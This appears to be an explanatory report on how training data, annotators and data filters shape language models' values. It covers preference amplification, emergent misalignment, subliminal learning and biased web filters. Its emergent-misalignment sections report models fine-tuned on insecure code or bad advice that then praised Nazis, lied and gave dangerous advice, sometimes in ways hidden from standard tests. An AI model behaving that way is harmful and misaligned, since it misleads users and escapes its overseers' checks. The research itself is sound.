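1. For each fine-tuning example, take the representation of the recorded answer and subtract that of the answer the model would have given. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected answer from the chosen one. Call the result $d_i$.
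2. For each value $v$, use the test's sample answers to find a direction $u_v$ that represents favouring that value.
3. Average the match between the two over all $N$ examples:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \cdot u_v$$

4. Rank the values by this score. The prediction is that those at the top will rise most.

The representation can come from a separate program that summarises text or from the model's own activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it reads the answer. A third version replaces the differences in step 1 with gradients, which indicate how an example would change those activations.

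For most of the models the researchers trained, the predicted ranking matched the real one better than chance. Text summaries worked better for fine-tuning, and activations worked better for DPO. A random 1 per cent of the examples gave nearly the same prediction as the full dataset. Training on a dataset of faulty computer code lowered some safety-related values, although the dataset contained only programming. Predictions from activations correlated moderately with the real changes for this dataset, but text summaries could not predict the drop in safety-related values.

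The method failed on both of Olmo's own fine-tuning rounds and on the harmlessness pairs. Where it worked, much of its success may come from predicting just whether the model will refuse more or less often, because so many of the values change together. The researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive".

Changing the data gave a clearer result. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than fine-tuning on all of it, because the other half made the model less safe.

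### Sixty per cent in, 72 per cent out

None of these experiments controlled how many examples supported each side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using American survey questions where the majority answer differed between two groups. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They had 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion.

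The researchers set half the questions aside and reworded each of the others 25 times. Each training example paired a reworded question with the majority answer of one of the two groups. They used eleven mixtures of these examples, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. They then tested the models on the original wording of the questions they had reworded and on the questions they had set aside.

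Three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, each went through five training paths. One path was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, here eight, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. Answers were rewarded for matching one group's majority answer, and the mixture set how often each group's answer was used. Only the last stage of each path used an uneven mixture.

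Let $p$ be the first group's share of the examples, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5\\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

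Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a mixture with 60 per cent Democratic answers. When the model's answer matched either party's, it matched the Democrats' 72 per cent of the time, giving an agreement score of 0.72. Subtracting the Democratic share of the mixture gives an amplification score of $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$. With 40 per cent Democratic answers, the agreement score was 0.26, so the amplification score was 0.14 in the Republicans' favour. When 80 per cent of the answers came from college graduates, the agreement score was 0.97.

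The table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, in percentage points.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups showed amplification. On uncovered questions, the models still leaned toward the group with more examples, but usually by less than that group's lead in the data. The effect on uncovered questions was clearest for mixtures between 30 and 70 per cent and levelled off outside that range. Amplification on covered questions persisted when Liu and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and when they added five times as many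 general-knowledge examples to the SFT data.

### How much of this is real amplification?

Part of the effect comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues count only the model's most probable option, which is like sampling at a temperature near zero, and that alone can turn a 60/40 split into 100/0. Llama may have scored 0.72 and not 1 because individual questions do not all split 60/40. If chance decides which of a question's 25 rewordings get the Democratic answer, about 15 per cent of the questions will get mostly Republican answers. A model that learned every question's split exactly would then score about 0.85.

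Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model's full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. Their new score compares the model's probabilities with how each group really answered, and it can mistake a faithful copy for an extreme one. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans choose option A over option B. The training data records only majority answers, so every Democratic example says A and every Republican one says B. After a 60/40 mixture, a perfect copy chooses A 60 per cent of the time. That is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans, who are only 10 points apart, and the score comes to

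$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{2 \times 0.10} = 1,$$

which is the highest possible agreement with the Democrats.

The models' certainty is better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities on all options, to 1, for complete certainty. After training on an even mixture, models trained with SFT alone scored below 0.25, while those whose training included DPO averaged between about 0.7 and more than 0.9. At an ordinary sampling temperature, users would therefore probably see both sides of each question from an SFT model, but mostly one side of each question after DPO.

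Asking the models to reason before answering largely removed the amplification. Another model wrote the reasoning for the SFT and DPO examples, arguing for whichever answer each example required. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the mixture. After reasoning, the models were nearly certain of each answer, so they matched the mixture's proportions across the whole questionnaire by siding with one group on some questions and the other group on the rest.

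### Which further training restores balance

Retraining a model on a roughly even mixture can correct its existing preference for one group. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven versions of each model on party questions, with mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They then gave every version a second round of SFT. Each version agreed equally with the two parties when the second mixture was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic, whatever its starting point.

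With DPO, an even mixture left the models close to where they started. The reason lies in the loss function, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If answer A is the chosen one in a share $p$ of the pairs and B in the rest, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

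where $\beta$ is a constant that Liu and colleagues set to 0.1. When $p$ is 0.5, the last factor is 1, so the best solution is not to move at all, however one-sided the model already is. The loss for SFT contains no starting copy and is lowest when A has probability $p$.

The exponent also explains why DPO amplifies the majority preference. With $p$ at 0.6, DPO multiplies the odds on A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If 60 per cent of doctors prefer the answer that aims for the longest life, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving that answer 98 per cent of the time. Sampling from a 60/40 split at a temperature of 0.1 would have the same effect.

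By this formula, a model that favours B by 1,000 to 1 becomes balanced when A is the chosen answer in 67 per cent of the pairs. The Llama version trained only on Republican answers came close to this, reaching rough balance when 70 per cent of the pairs favoured the Democratic answer.

GRPO has a different weakness, because it learns from differences in reward among the eight answers the model writes. A model that picks the same option 99 per cent of the time will pick it all eight times in 92 per cent of cases, and identical answers don't show which option is better. When GRPO followed DPO, no mixture restored balance in 4 of Llama's eleven versions, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's. This path also has the lowest amplification in the table, probably because GRPO hardly changes a model whose answers are nearly all the same. Low amplification therefore doesn't mean that a curator can easily correct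 the model.

Two models with the same agreement score may also differ in how easily they change. Liu and colleagues told Llama models that favoured the Democrats to ignore the question and give the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, 14 per cent of the Democratic answers flipped if SFT had already favoured the Democrats, compared with 39 per cent if SFT had left the model neutral. They also found that the last stage had not erased the effects of the earlier one. Undoing half of the last stage's changes to the model's parameters flipped 59 per cent of the Democratic answers when the earlier stage had favoured the Republicans, but only 1 per cent when both stages had favoured the Democrats.

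### What the tests measure

A multiple-choice test is easy to repeat, and researchers can compare the results directly with surveys of people, but the models may learn something other than opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the trend mostly reversed, so that models trained on more Democratic examples agreed less with Democrats. The models had evidently learned, at least partly, which option number to give. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially in models whose training went beyond SFT.

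The evangelical majority answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of the covered religion questions, so a model might simply learn to prefer high numbers, which could make it seem to have picked up a religious outlook on the uncovered questions as well. The experiment shows that the mixture controls how a model fills in a questionnaire in a familiar format, but not that the model would argue for the same side in conversation.

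The questionnaire also exaggerates the difference between the groups. If a question has two options, and 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other choose the first, the groups' majority answers are opposites. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' answers have similar distributions on many of the questions.

Judge-scored tests use free text, which is closer to how people use chatbots, but the results depend on the judge and its labels. Two members of Bhatia's team checked 100 of GPT-4o's ratings and agreed with 92 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 per cent of 25,000 answers. This suggests the labels are stable, although the two models may share the same errors. The labels can also be vague. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to support or oppose "elections and politics", one of the eleven topics.

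A single habit, such as refusing requests, can also distort many judge-scored values at once. Among 12 leading models, the Olmo researchers found that many of the value rankings closely followed how often each value's top-rated answer was a refusal. The Claude models ranked values high when that answer was often a refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked those values low. When the researchers rebuilt the test without refusals, changes in the values still tended to follow the same pattern, though less closely. The test may therefore measure far fewer separate things than the 265 values it lists.

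Neither format tests what a model does when it has to act. A chatbot that picks "ask the patient first" on a form, or writes a good paragraph in favour of it, may still recommend an operation without asking.

### From teacher to student

Developers often use distillation, in which a small model is trained on answers written by a larger one, the demonstrator. Liu and colleagues tested whether the larger model's values pass to the smaller one even when the examples contain no opinions. They took pairs of Llama models that leaned toward opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on those answers.

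On average, students of a teacher that favoured the first group agreed with that group slightly more than students of the opposite teacher did. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 percentage points, while their students' scores differed by 3.6, 1.5 and 5.6 points, depending on the student model. On uncovered questions, the students' scores differed by 3.8, 1.0 and 3.8 points.

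The teachers' tendency to pick certain option numbers may explain some of this, because the common-sense puzzles used numbered options and some opposing teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". It cannot easily explain all of it, since the gap also appeared with lettered exam questions and free-text mathematics answers. The students' gaps are averages over many runs, and a gap of one or two points would hardly be noticeable in a single model.

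### Annotators and contractions

People paid to write or compare answers may also pass on traits that no curator chose. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for traces of Nigerian English in Meta's Llama models. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria. If Nigerian annotators had influenced the style of Llama 2, that influence should be weaker in Llama 3.1.

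Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same prompts and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred. Chooi then measured how far these frequencies were from those in collections of Nigerian and American English. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Training as a chatbot moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it.

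Part of the difference was that the chat version of Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", as formal Nigerian English does, while Llama 3.1 favoured the contraction "it's". The evidence was inconclusive on "delve", a word whose use by chatbots some people attribute to Nigerian annotators. Its count rose after chat training in both models, from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1.

The annotators are only one possible cause. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI's services but has no direct confirmation, and Meta may have changed other parts of its training between the two releases. The Nigerian collection of English also contains only written texts, while the word pairs typical of the American one, such as "do you", "i was" and "and then", look more like conversation or storytelling, so Llama 2 may simply have become more formal.

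Style also differs from values, and a person's preference for "it is" reveals nothing about their view of immigration. Chooi proposes a cleaner test that would start with identical models, fine-tune them on the same data, and change only which English-speaking population the annotators come from. Adding questions about values to that experiment would show whether a model picks up annotators' opinions along with their style.

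## Do models learn more from exemplars than their curators intended?

A curator can read every answer in a training set and still not know what a model will learn from it. Models trained on Liu and colleagues' survey data learned which option number to pick as well as which party to agree with, because the two were often correlated.

Suppose a hospital collects answers from doctors who ask patients what they want before recommending a treatment, and all these doctors happen to write informally. A model trained on the answers could learn to ask first, to write informally, or both. Let $v$ be 1 if an answer asks first and −1 if it doesn't, let $s$ be 1 if it is informal and −1 if it is formal, and suppose the model favours an answer with probability $\sigma(c_v v + c_s s)$. In the training data $v$ and $s$ are always equal, so the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients. If the sum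 is 4, the model favours an informal answer that asks first with probability 0.98, whether $c_v$ is 3 and $c_s$ is 1 or the other way round. It favours a formal answer that asks first with probability 0.88 if $c_v$ is 3, but 0.12 if $c_v$ is 1.

### A value tied to a surface feature

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this ambiguity. They show a language model a series of one user's choices between two AI tools. For example, the user always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and never adapts. Either the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adapting) could explain every choice. They then swap the surface features, and the model has to predict whether the user would pick a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects its errors and adapts.

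The values are six moral duties, such as fidelity and justice, and five social values, such as tradition and benevolence. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites that crowd workers mostly rated as matters of taste. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew 400 combinations from eight fields, including healthcare and law. They asked each model 12,000 questions after showing it 5, 20 or 40 examples.

Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average and the surface feature the other 70 per cent. The share that followed the value ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference, which makes sense, because a fortieth example that pairs the same value and feature adds no information about which one matters. Instructing the models to go by the value raised the average to 33 per cent, and asking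 them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

It is hard to say how bad 30 per cent is, because the examples support both readings equally and no single question has a provably correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict that the user will follow the value. In their human checks, people who knew what the user valued predicted the user's choice 91 per cent of the time. But the models had to work out the value from examples and these people didn't, so the checks don't show whether people would do better at the models' task.

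The benchmark also put its examples in the prompt and involved no fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on thousands of examples might show the opposite tendency, and so might the much stronger models of late 2026. The examples would still be ambiguous to any learner. A curator first has to notice that the value and the feature occur together, and can then remove the ambiguity by adding examples that have one without the other, such as formal answers that ask first.

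### The same code, requested for a reason

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

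They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The harmful dataset and the second control had identical answers, so a curator who read only the answers could not have told them apart.

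Later experiments found the same effect with bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice in the same fields.

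In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained on obviously wrong advice with models trained on subtly wrong advice in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. A curator skimming the data would therefore have been more likely to approve the more harmful version.

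### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that training changes which kind of character the model imitates. Suppose the assistant in the examples is initially well-meaning with odds of 1,000 to 1, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. Ten such answers multiply the odds of malice by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would be equally likely to supply it, so the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1 regardless of the number of examples. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but the calculation agrees with the results of Betley and colleagues' controls.

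The models' internal activity also provides evidence. Wang and colleagues studied it with a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. The features exist before fine-tuning, so a few thousand examples may only need to bring out a character the model can already imitate.

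In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether an innocent explanation for the bad answers would stop misalignment from spreading. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it when testing the model. Misalignment fell sharply, although the training answers were unchanged. In the insecure-code test, a similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaw had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

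They also found broad misalignment after training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes did not cause it. This is worrying for a curator who wants to include minority views, because a decent but unusual answer might have side effects that a common one doesn't. But tastes in music are very different from views about medical treatment, and nobody seems to have tested how far the result extends.

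A competing explanation is that any further fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. The controls suggest that this is not the full explanation, since good advice on the same subjects should weaken it too. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, collected the most upvoted and most downvoted answers to the same chemistry questions from a public website, and fine-tuning on either set caused broad misalignment. The downvoted answers caused more, as the first explanation would predict. The misalignment from the upvoted answers must have another cause, and lost safety training is a plausible one.

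### Human authors and model authors

The chemistry answers are also unusual because people wrote them, whereas most datasets that cause emergent misalignment came from language models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written material, including vulnerable code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave many incoherent ones. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every dataset.

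Vetter and colleagues compared human and model authors more directly. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. They turned some of these pages into questions and answers, keeping the content and tone of the human text. Training on these pairs produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers on the same content, training on them produced up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, with less than 10 per cent incoherent. Under the same settings, model-written pairs based on random web pages produced 4.0 per cent misaligned answers, so both the subject matter and the way it was written contributed.

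It is unclear whether the phrasing or the tidier question-and-answer format caused the difference. Either way, a curator can't assume that a model's rewrite of a human answer will have the same effect as the original.

What a model learns can also depend on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, and each example included an instruction to answer wrongly. They then gave the model the same instruction with unrelated questions. About 12 per cent of its answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and about 22 per cent if Qwen3-32B had. They saw a similar difference when they trained DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

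### Reversed, or only hidden?

Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. With good health advice instead of secure code, the score was 0.5 per cent. Mixing good examples with the bad ones also helped. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only when three quarters of the data was insecure.

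Dubiński and colleagues suspected that some of these cures only hid the problem. They repeated the test questions with prompts that resembled the training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string or saying the request had a legitimate purpose. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | GPT-4o, ordinary prompts | GPT-4o, similar prompts | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompts | GPT-4.1, similar prompts |
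|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | near 0 | 0.3 | near 0 | 7.1 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

The top row weakens the most important control in the original experiment, though only for GPT-4.1. A stated purpose still helps a lot, but it may confine the bad behaviour to similar requests without removing it. The other rows show that a standard test can mislead, since 10 per cent good chat was enough to make the models look almost free of bad behaviour.

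Much less misalignment remained after further training on good data. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of the coding-style prompts, compared with zero for the original model.

A curator could also look for signs of misalignment inside the model. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, which a curator checking a new dataset usually would not know.

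### Numbers from a model that loves cats

In emergent misalignment, an expert could at least find the flaw in each answer. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in 2025 in which there was nothing to find. Their method, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it, has four steps:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
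2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In what may be a related case, Liu and colleagues' distilled students picked up slight political leanings from answers to mathematics questions.

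The effect seems to require a teacher and student that share a starting model, a condition that Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, attribute to earlier work. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and a little extra training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the number prompts with respect to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of training on squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by

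$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's parameters therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different parameters, its derivatives would differ from the teacher's and the guarantee would no longer hold. Even when both start from the same parameters, the calculation does not show that the student will move far enough to name cats.

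A teacher that was only told to love cats has the same parameters as before, so its effect on the student needs a slightly different explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the student removed nearly all of the effect.

Nief and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable way to pass on a trait. They worked mainly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and it vanished when they fine-tuned the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent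 of its answers, up from 9 per cent. The rate was 20 per cent with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, and 13 per cent with no system prompt. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

These results make accidental transfer less likely in practice, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), and a test for the teacher's own trait can miss these.

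If the trait does transfer, reading the examples more carefully won't help, because an identical-looking list of numbers from another model would not transmit it. Changing the demonstrator should help more, and a curator who distils answers from a model with a known fault would be safer training a student from a different model family.

### A judge that writes nothing

Kim and Choi removed the teacher's text. Their students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each list. Reinforcement learning then made the high-scoring lists more likely. Kim and Choi paired each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from the other effects of training.

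After correcting for the number of tests, Kim and Choi found that the student's preference shifted toward its judge's animal in 17 of the 46 combinations of model, judge, list type and animals. In lists of numbers, the trace was a slight preference for larger or smaller ones. The shifts in students' preferences were small. To illustrate their size, Kim and Choi give the example of a 7 per cent change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several cases the animal that students named when asked did not measurably change. Judges from the other model family also favoured particular lists, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

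Even a curator who only scores other people's examples may not be neutral. The scores determine what a learner copies, and a consistent quirk in the scoring can affect the learner even when nobody could detect it in any single score. The evidence so far comes from two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

### Raters from four countries

None of this shows that human annotators pass on hidden traits. In a small, informal study at Stanford, researchers looked for such an effect using preference data from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The study resembles the experiment Chooi proposed, except that the conversations also differed between countries. They took about 600 pairs of answers per country from everyday conversations, excluding conversations meant to be about values or controversial subjects. They then trained four copies of a small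 Qwen model with DPO, one on each country's choices.

The models' answers to international survey questions were compared with the answers of people in each country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched their own countries better than the other three by about 0.02. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries worse, by 0.03 and 0.02. All four results were within the margin of error.

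The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. Three of 22 measures of style differed reliably between the models, when about one would be expected to by chance. A classifier that used all 22 measures identified which model had written a text 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

This is weak evidence that no transfer occurs, because the model had only half a billion parameters and the datasets were small. But the result is what we would expect from the account of subliminal learning. A human rater and a language model share no starting parameters, so the calculation for teacher and student does not apply to them. If people's unstated opinions do reach a model, they are more likely to do so through ordinary patterns, such as a preference for cautious answers, that someone could find by comparing the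 groups' choices.

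## Who picks the exemplars for language models, and what do they disclose?

Companies that build language models rarely publish who their models learned to copy or why those people were chosen. Without both pieces of information, no one can trace a model's habits back to those people. The companies also choose examples in more than one way. They use a program to select web pages for a new model to learn from, hire and instruct people to write answers, and increasingly have another model write the answers instead.

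### Whose writing resembles Wikipedia?

A base model learns to predict web text with the same loss as behaviour cloning, so everyone whose pages enter the training data is a demonstrator. Web crawls contain spam, boilerplate and pornography, which developers try to filter out. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from text that OpenAI considered good, which consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Pages with higher scores were more likely to enter the training data, so OpenAI's choice of a small set of exemplars influenced which other web pages the model learned to imitate.

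Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. On average, larger schools scored higher, as did schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Take a city school with 2,000 students, in an area where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Compare it with a school of 500 students in a county that is 80 per cent rural, where 15 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The home values differ by three doublings and the school sizes by two, so Gururangan and colleagues' estimates predict a difference in score of

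$$0.069 \times 0.8 + 0.059 \times 0.45 + 0.010 \times 3 + 0.006 \times 2 \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points. However, the school characteristics they measured explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

A student's topic can affect the score more than where the student lives. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. A rural student who wrote about the election would probably outscore a city student who reviewed a restaurant. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

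The filter's scores did not match several other measures of quality. They did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable news outlets, even in a comparison of more than 17,000 articles. On English exam essays, the scores correlated with the examiners' marks at only 0.12, while answering one question about advertising raised the score by 67 points. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry tended to score lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus suits every purpose, and that curators should explain what they include.

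### Game developers in, home inspectors out

School newspapers are a narrow test, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They ran ten filters, six that judge quality and four that detect English, on one other page from each site. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote the page, keeping only the best-scoring tenth of all pages would keep about 10 per cent of each group's pages, and removing only the worst-scoring tenth would remove about 10 per cent of each group's pages. The table shows how far four classifiers departed from these rates.

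| Text used as the model of quality | A favoured group, and share of its pages kept | A disfavoured group, and share of its pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | News correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit links only | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

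The classifiers favour people who write about the same subjects as the reference texts. Lucy and colleagues also tested a filter that scores text by how predictable it is to a model trained on Wikipedia. Across 50 topics, its average scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the Wikipedia classifier, so two curators who agree on the exemplars may still keep different pages if they use different methods.

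One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained English text that the detector misclassified, for example because it included foreign place names.

Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, and a country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the effect was small. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some authors would rather be left out of training data. They tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine several and seldom document the details, so the study can't show whose pages were filtered out of any particular commercial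 model's training data.

Some newer filters use language models' ratings or writing to help choose which human authors later models will learn from. For FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset from 2024, the company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. It then trained a classifier to imitate those ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. Another public project from 2024, DataComp-LM, trained its filter to recognise text that resembled popular Reddit explanations and a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4.

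### Hiring people who agree with you

Developers next choose whom to hire to write example answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Applicants had to flag sensitive text and rank answers, and OpenAI's researchers compared the applicants' choices with their own. The researchers also rated the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. OpenAI described this process in its paper, which makes InstructGPT unusually well documented.

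Such a test can exclude careless applicants, but it can also exclude people with different values. Suppose 60 per cent of the doctors who apply for a writing job share the researchers' view that treatment should aim for the longest life, and 40 per cent would ask the patient first. The test has 20 questions, and applicants must agree with the researchers on at least 16. If doctors in the first group agree on each question with probability 0.9, about 96 per cent of them pass. If those in the second group agree with probability 0.7, about 24 per cent pass. Their share among the people hired is then

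$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.24}{0.4 \times 0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.96} \approx 0.14.$$

The minority shrinks from 40 to 14 per cent before anyone writes an answer, and no one could tell from counting the finished examples that it was ever larger.

The business has since grown and become harder to observe. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies such as Turing and Mercor have entered the market, and that Scale AI has made a major deal with Meta. Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Rojas (2025) reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that teaching a system to write autopsy reports requires people to sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images. Such work generally pays only a few dollars, and workers from Kenya to Colombia are campaigning for better conditions.

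SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites business records that list almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. It found that AI developers often hide their use of data workers and rarely disclose whether the work is done in-house or through intermediaries. A developer that uses many intermediaries may not know who wrote its exemplars.

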